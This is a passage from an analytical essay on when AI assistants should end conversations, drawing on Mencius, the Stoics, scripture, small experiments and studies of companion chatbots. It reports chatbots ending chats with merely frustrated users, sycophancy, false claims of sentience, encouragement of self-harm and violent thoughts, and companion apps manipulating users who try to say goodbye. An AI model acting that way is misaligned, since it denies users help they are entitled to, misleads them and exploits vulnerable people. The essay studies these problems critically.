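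Ordinary frustration also deserves more trials because it is so common. Suppose, for illustration, that 990 of every 1,000 hostile conversations involve frustrated people and 10 involve real cruelty. A model that ended 2% of the conversations with frustrated people and 80% of those with cruel ones would end about 20 conversations with frustrated people and 8 with cruel ones. Most of the conversations it ended would then be with people whom Anthropic's policy exempts. Mehta notes that some users have complained online about Claude ending ordinary disagreements, though nobody has counted these complaints.

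Mehta also tested whether having the tool changed how the model spoke when it stayed. A separate copy of Sonnet 4.6 rated every transcript from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, without being told which conversations had included the tool. Firmness barely changed, though one might expect it to increase on Hirschman's account of exit and voice. The model was slightly more appeasing when it could leave, by 0.47 points under verbal abuse and 0.44 under persistent harmful requests.

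Both increases are uncertain. The plausible range for the first is 0.02 to 0.92, which barely excludes zero, and with so many qualities and situations compared, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. Across all the conversations, appeasement changed by 0.07, which is compatible with no effect. The model that rated the transcripts was also a copy of the one being rated and may share its blind spots, although a different Claude model reviewed a sample and broadly agreed. The safest reading is that the tool did not make the model stand up for itself.

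Mehta suggests that the words "last resort" in the instructions may have made the model less likely to escalate in any way. Alternatively, the model may not have treated insults as the kind of abuse that justified leaving. When it left, it reported a reason, which was never abuse.

The tool also depended on the model's judgement about harmful requests. In two of the 16 conversations in that group, the model supplied information it should have withheld and did not end the chat. It had not recognised the requests as harmful, so it had no reason to leave.

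Anthropic's own products could behave differently. Mehta gave Sonnet 4.6 a home-made tool and a short paragraph of rules, while Anthropic can train its models to use the real tool and adjust the instructions. The scripts also did not include slurs or the most extreme abuse. Sixteen streams of fairly mild insults may fall well short of what Anthropic means by extreme cases, and if so, the model was right to stay.

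### What Claude models report about abusive users

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Some of these cards include interviews with the model about its welfare. Mehta quotes the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from 2026. In automated interviews, the model described itself as "consistently negative" about dealing with abusive users. The ability to leave some interactions was also among the few welfare-related wishes it raised unprompted. Yet when interviewers asked directly, it usually answered that it would rather try to help an abusive user than leave.

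A person could easily give all of these answers, even though they may seem inconsistent. Many nurses, for example, would like the right to walk away from a violent patient but would hardly ever use it. The model also suggested that Anthropic make the tool available wherever people use the model, which would close the gap between the ban and its enforcement.

Mehta sees the interviews as a prediction of what Sonnet 4.6 did. The interviews fit its behavior well, though the two concern different models and neither proves anything about feelings. A language model learns from what people have written about abuse, and Anthropic then trains it to be helpful. A model trained this way would probably say that it dislikes abuse and prefers to help, whether or not it has feelings about either.

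The same doubt applies to a figure in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which, according to Goa, reports that the model gave itself a 15% to 20% probability of being conscious. In 2025, Fish, who researches model welfare at Anthropic, had put the chance at 15% for a Claude model. The model may have learned from public discussion that thoughtful people give figures of about this size, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

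### Whether there is anyone to protect

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks measures like these are based on a mistake. In his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argued that there is no evidence that today's models are conscious, but that AI will soon seem conscious enough to convince many people, who will then demand rights and protection for it. He thinks research on model welfare encourages this belief and distracts from the welfare of beings that certainly can suffer. Goa counts Suleyman and Pope Leo XIV among the public figures who reject the idea that AI could be conscious.

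Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has or will ever have moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. It looks for measures that take little to implement and would reduce the harm if Claude does have moral status.

Anthropic's argument that the measure does little harm answers the charge that the company has assumed its conclusion, but only if the harm really is small. For users it nearly always is, since they can start a new chat with one click. Suleyman worries about the harm to society if millions of people come to believe that their chatbot can suffer. Anthropic's argument does not address that harm, and neither side has measured it. A survey that asked people about AI consciousness before and after they learned of the tool could begin to do so.

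The argument also assumes that if a model did have interests, leaving would be good for it, which nobody knows. In the Mythos Preview interviews, the model usually preferred to stay and help, so an instruction to leave more readily might go against the preferences the tool is meant to respect. An *option* to leave is easier to defend, because the model can ignore it. Ensign and colleagues defend the option by comparing it with consent between people, though they doubt whether consent makes sense for a language model.

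Suleyman's objection has more force against Anthropic's 2026 ban on cruelty to its models than against the tool for ending conversations. Microsoft let Bing Chat end conversations without taking any view on its moral status, and a company could do the same to save computing costs or to stop people from wearing down a model's refusals. But the word "cruel" usually implies that the target can suffer, which is why people do not usually call it cruel to kick a vending machine. The phrase "persistent abuse" would have fit Anthropic's uncertainty better.

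Another possible justification for the ban does not depend on what Claude is. Chris Donnelly, the chief executive of Searchable, supports the ban partly because people who get used to demeaning a chatbot may start to treat other people the same way. If he is right, the ban protects those people and would be worth having even if Suleyman is correct about consciousness. But Searchable's data cannot show whether he is right, because they include only what people typed to chatbots.

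## When an AI assistant should disengage

Some worry that people who demean chatbots may go on to demean other people. This is a version of an old reason for leaving a conversation, the protection of third parties. If an assistant should sometimes leave regardless of its moral status, the reason must be that one or one of the other four: futility, compromise, the other person's good, or respect for the teaching or office.

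### Which of the old grounds carry over

A minister who resigned lost his office and salary, so his ruler could believe that he meant it. An assistant gives up neither when it ends a chat, so its exit is not the same evidence of sincerity. The user can also open a new chat at once, so the exit barely inconveniences them and achieves little. The company that runs the assistant sets the rules for leaving, and it has a financial interest in them because it may earn more if users stay and save computing costs if they go.

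The biggest difference is scale. If Mencius misjudged a visitor, he wronged one man, but a company that trains an assistant to leave slightly too readily makes it repeat that mistake with everyone who resembles the visitor. The company's decision is therefore more like drafting a monastic code, which has to work for many people, than like choosing to leave one conversation.

The traditional case for withdrawing from a hopeless conversation mostly doesn't apply to AI assistants. Seneca chose promising pupils because advice loses force when a teacher gives it to everybody, and the disciples in Matthew left unreceptive towns with others still to visit. An assistant can talk to millions of people at once, so talking to a hopeless user doesn't stop it from helping others. Futility is still a good reason to drop an argument.

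Respect for the teaching hardly applies either. Udayi was protecting the Dhamma, but much of an assistant's work is on spreadsheets and recipes, which an insult does not dishonour. An assistant could leave for the user's own good, but only if the user learns the reason, which Teng Geng did not.

Of the traditional reasons for withdrawing, the risk of being morally compromised applies best to AI assistants, because an assistant under pressure may do what it should refuse to do. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, cites evidence that chatbots can become less coherent and worse at maintaining boundaries as a conversation gets longer. Protecting third parties is also a reason that applies to assistants, though refusing a dangerous request protects them nearly as well as ending the conversation does.

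### Angry users who have a point

Consider a user whose accounting software has lost a week of work the night before a tax deadline. He swears at the assistant in every message and wants his files back.

Nearly every tradition would have the assistant help him. Mencius blamed bad harvests for young men's violence and would probably look for a similar cause here. The Buddha said the trouble of dealing with a difficult man is a trifle if one can do him good. Marcus Aurelius would avoid the abuse and carry on with the task. The rabbis held that abuse ends the duty to rebuke a sinner, but this man needs his files, and helping him doesn't require a rebuke. Aquinas would mention his manners only if that was likely to improve them. The Qur'an's verses about withdrawing from people who mock revelation do not apply to him.

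Xunzi told his readers not to answer ill-mannered questions, but he was writing about the study of the Way, for which he thought a rude student was not ready. A rude user who wants help recovering a file doesn't need that kind of readiness. The Buddhist rules on disrespectful listeners likewise cover only teaching the Dhamma, so a monk who followed them strictly could still help recover the file.

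EconoTimes reports mixed evidence that polite users get better answers, which weakens one reason a developer might have the assistant ask for courtesy. Ziqi Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that impolite wording often lowered performance in English, Chinese and Japanese, though extra courtesy did not reliably raise it. In a 50-question test that Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar ran in 2025, ChatGPT-4o averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite.

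Now suppose the assistant deleted the files itself by running the wrong command. Mencius would treat the abuse as a complaint, and Jesus and Rabbi Tarfon would point to the beam in the assistant's own eye. The Buddha sent Sudhamma back to apologise to the householder he had insulted. So the assistant should admit the mistake, repair what it can and overlook the swearing.

The traditions disagree about what to do if the abuse continues after the repair. Mencius would then ask himself whether he had really done his utmost, while the Rema held that a curse already ended the duty to correct someone. Epictetus is the worst guide here because he blamed only the listener.

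An assistant that has made a mistake may also be bad at finding it. Before it treats a user's anger as unprovoked, it could test its own work or have a second model read the exchange, as a witness does in Matthew 18.

### A polite user who ignores sound advice

Another user plans to put all her savings into one company's shares. The assistant explains the risk three times. Each time, she thanks it, agrees it has a point, and asks how to place the order.

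The *Qu Li* would have a minister resign at this stage, and Seneca might look for a more promising pupil. Most of the others would only change the subject. Confucius told a disciple to stop advising a friend when it was no use, the Buddha recommended equanimity, and Aquinas allowed a friend to withhold a warning that would do harm. Maimonides would persist until she hit him and said she would not listen, but his rule concerns wrongdoing, and being rash with one's own money is not obviously a sin. The New Testament's warnings and the Qur'an's verses about mockers also concern wrongdoing, so they don't obviously apply here either.

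The rule for ministers fits this case badly because a minister who stayed drew a salary from a ruler whose policies affected everyone, whereas she is risking only her own savings. She may also be right, in which case she was never hopeless in Fritz's sense. The assistant should drop the subject and answer her other questions. It should bring up the risk again only if something changes, such as if she mentions borrowing money to buy more shares.

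### Repeated requests for something harmful

In one of Mehta's test conversations, a user who claimed to be a journalist asked how recruiters pull teenagers into violent movements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the techniques in general terms. When the user demanded the recruiters' exact lines, it declined and pointed to research groups and court documents. The user kept pushing, and on the fifth message the model refused again and ended the chat.

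All the traditions would have the assistant refuse to write the script. Mencius praised a charioteer for a similar refusal, and the Stoics thought a party should break up when tyrants force the guests to do shameful things. The traditions differ on how long to stay after refusing. The Qur'an tells believers to leave as soon as the mockery starts and lets them return when the subject changes. The letter to Titus allows two warnings and the *Qu Li* three protests, while the Buddhist community appealed to a stubborn monk many times. The two disciples whom Confucius called mere functionaries would have kept their posts and refused only the worst orders.

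Ending a chat adds protection beyond a refusal only if pressure builds up within a conversation, as the evidence on long chats suggests it can. If each attempt instead had a fixed 1% chance of getting past the assistant, twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 18% of the time, whether the user made them in one chat or in twenty. To reduce the number of attempts, the company has to restrict the account. In Aquinas's terms, the company acts as a judge, who can compel people, and the assistant as a friend, who can only talk to them.

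### Cruelty that serves no purpose

The next user doesn't want help with anything. For an hour he thinks up ways to humiliate the assistant, ignores every question about what he needs, and starts again whenever it changes the subject.

The traditions come closest to agreeing that one may leave when the other person is abusive. Benedict's monks would politely ask such a guest to leave. A Buddhist community could refuse alms from a lay person who abused its monks, and Jesus warned against throwing pearls to pigs. Marcus Aurelius would keep out of the person's way, and Mencius would at least stop arguing. Maimonides asks for the most patience. His duty to correct a wrongdoer lasts until the wrongdoer hits the person correcting him, so read literally, it would never end for an assistant, which can't be hit. Aquinas would ask whether the assistant was leaving to keep the person from getting worse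 or only to spare itself.

The best argument for leaving is that staying helps nobody. The user has no problem to solve, and on Stoic premises he harms only himself. If the model has interests, protecting them is a further reason to leave.

The assistant cannot be sure that a user's cruelty has no purpose, but it can ask whether the user is writing a story or testing the assistant. Some people will lie, but a novelist can answer the question in one line.

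### An abusive user who may be in danger

The last user is just as insulting, but some of his messages suggest that he may hurt himself. The assistant should stay.

Benedict sent wise older monks to console a man he had excluded. Epictetus kept arguing with a friend who had resolved to die. The Buddhist rules on teaching make exceptions for the sick, and Mencius praised Zisi for staying in a state that was under threat. The Qur'an tells believers to leave mockers only until the subject changes, as it has in this conversation.

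Some rules, read literally, would still let the assistant leave. The user has cursed, which was enough for the Rema, and he may have ignored more than the two warnings in Titus. But those rules limit how long one person must keep correcting another, and this man needs protection more than correction.

The assistant should ask whether the user is safe, tell them how to reach a crisis line or emergency services, and help them contact someone they trust. It should not argue about the insults. Some users will pretend to be in danger to keep the assistant talking. The assistant should accept this, because prolonging a chat by mistake does far less harm than ending one by mistake.

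Staying in a conversation helps only if the assistant responds well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts a third of the time. A developer who forbids an assistant to leave users who disclose such thoughts therefore also has to train it in what to say to them.

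### Six limits on leaving

These cases suggest six limits, and each has a source much older than chatbots.

1. Mencius would have the assistant check its own conduct first. It should reread the conversation for errors and needless refusals, and correct any it finds.
2. The letter to Titus and Benedict's Rule both require warnings. A useful warning names the conduct and tells the user that the chat will end if it continues.
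3. The Qur'an has believers leave a subject before they give up on the people discussing it. An assistant can likewise decline one topic and offer to go on with anything else.
4. The Buddhist rules on teaching exempt the sick. An assistant should exempt anyone who may be in serious distress, even if it is unsure.
5. Marcus Aurelius moved away from a rough opponent without treating him as an enemy. An assistant's last message should not scold the user or diagnose them.
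6. A Buddhist preceptor must forgive a dismissed pupil who apologises. An assistant should also leave the user a way back, and can ask for less, since a new chat without the abuse is apology enough.

Whether a user can start fresh after the assistant disengages depends partly on what the assistant remembers. EconoTimes notes that Claude has an optional memory that can carry context from one chat to the next. A user whose past insults are remembered doesn't really get a fresh start, but forgetting them also erases the evidence of repeated abuse. One compromise would be to keep only a count of warnings and let it expire.

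Users also need a way to challenge a mistaken exit. Anthropic invites them to give feedback when Claude ends a chat unexpectedly, which is useful, but the feedback goes to the company that wrote the rule. Thanissaro advised a wrongly suspended monk to look for judges whom both sides respect, but users have no such judges.

### How often a detector would be wrong

Real cruelty is probably rare, so even a good detector can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is truly abusive, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. Suppose also that the assistant leaves whenever the detector flags a conversation.

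If 100 in a million conversations are abusive, a detector might catch 90 of them but also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 conversations. An assistant that leaves every flagged conversation would then leave 10,089, of which only 90, or about 0.9%, are abusive enough to warrant it.

Some of the 9,999 people would be in serious trouble. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users express suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the assistant would end conversations with about 15 such people for every 90 abusers. This figure is rough because the estimate counts weekly users, not conversations. The true number could be higher if people in distress are more likely to swear.

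Waiting for repeated evidence helps a great deal. The table shows the results when the assistant leaves only after the detector has flagged the same conversation at several separate points, assuming its errors at each point are independent.

| Flags required | Abusive conversations ended | Other conversations ended | Share of exits that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 45% |
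| 3 | 73 | 1 | 99% |

For each extra flag an assistant waits for before disengaging, it misses a tenth of the abusive conversations it would otherwise catch but avoids 99% of the false alarms, so waiting for a third flag is worthwhile.

In practice, the errors will not be independent. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from novelists, testers and other people whose messages look abusive every time. All three checks would flag them, so only about 7% of exits would be warranted.

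The assistant therefore needs different kinds of evidence, not just the same reading three times. It can ask what the user wants, correct its own mistake, or give a warning, and then see how the user responds. An innocent person will usually react differently from a cruel one to at least one of these. Besides being courteous, a warning can help the assistant tell the two apart, which is a reason to give one even to someone who seems certain to ignore it.

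### Ending a chat for the user's own good

Some chats harm the user even though the user enjoys them and no one is being abusive. A chatbot may encourage someone's delusion, or become so important to a person that it crowds out the rest of their life. In such cases an assistant might end the conversation for the user's sake, as Mencius claimed to do when he declined to teach someone.

The chat logs give some support to this argument. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest or friendship. Jared Moore told Stanford University (2026) that chatbots often put a user's delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss the evidence against them. If the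 chatbot is reinforcing the delusion, closing the chat at least interrupts that. Arguing with the user may not work as well, since psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not change.

However, these 19 people had all reported being harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore cannot show how common such spirals are, or whether ending a chat would stop one. The long conversations may have caused the romantic talk, or the romantic talk may have made the conversations longer. Users may also be able to get around a closed chat easily. One participant had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations.

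People who depend on a chatbot might benefit from a break, but they may also suffer from it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, one user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack on waking up to find the site unavailable.

Ni and Yang argue that a sudden cut-off can itself harm people who are already vulnerable. They point out that a therapist who ends treatment without a transition is guilty of abandonment. They propose that a chatbot explain its limits early, acknowledge the user's distress, offer a choice of next steps and help plan one. They have no new data, and their main example is one anonymous post. Still, the comparison with therapy is reasonable, because a user can feel abandoned even if the chatbot has no feelings about leaving.

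Who ends the relationship also seems to matter. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts from five Reddit communities about losing an AI companion, for example through an update, a shutdown or the user's own decision. People who had chosen to leave showed more closure, but they may already have been readier to leave, so this does not prove that the choice helped. One man who uninstalled an app for the sake of his wife and children still wrote that he felt empty.

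The same study found that people who thought the change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. This complicates the advice to let users return. An abusive user benefits from knowing that he can return, but a dependent user may spend weeks trying to recover a lost companion. The assistant could let her return for ordinary help without resuming the romantic role-play.

The wording of the exit also matters. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious* warns that seemingly conscious AI may trigger delusions, and criticises the idea of a chatbot's right to end conversations. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) cites a study in which people who believed chatbots were sentient were also more likely to be strongly attached to them and to use them compulsively. A chatbot that said it was leaving because it felt hurt could strengthen that belief. It would do better to explain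 that the product has limits and that these are not a judgement on the user.

A detector of dependence would also flag many people by mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users. With the error rates used in the calculation above, only about 12% of the people flagged would be attached in this way.

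This evidence favours trying to change the conversation before ending it. The assistant can stop agreeing with the delusion, decline to play a lover, suggest a break and encourage the user to call a friend. A user wrongly judged to be at risk loses very little from these steps. Ending the chat makes sense only if they fail and the conversation itself is harming the user. Even then, the assistant should give notice first, and it should never end the chat when the user may be in danger.

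### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Many companion apps have the opposite fault and try to keep users who want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six apps by having a language model play the user for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app.

PolyBuzz answered 59% of the goodbyes with emotional manipulation, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The 37% average that other writers quote covers only these five. The sixth app, the wellness-focused Flourish, never did it, so companion apps can avoid it. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Some chatbots implied that they would suffer, and others described physically holding the user back.

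In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When it wished them a peaceful day, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity helped explain this effect, and anger helped explain why people wrote more after the pushier replies, but enjoyment explained neither.

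The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely. One participant, whose chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

These apps resemble the princes of Mencius's day, who tried to seize departing ministers. Epictetus's advice to stay without complaining also assumed that people were free to leave.

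Letting people leave when they say goodbye is probably the easiest protection against dependence. It needs no detector, because users have already said they are leaving, and it lets them end the conversation on their own terms. It would not protect everyone, since only 12% to 23% of the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined contained a farewell. But the share rose with the length of the conversation and passed half among the most engaged users, who are presumably most at risk.
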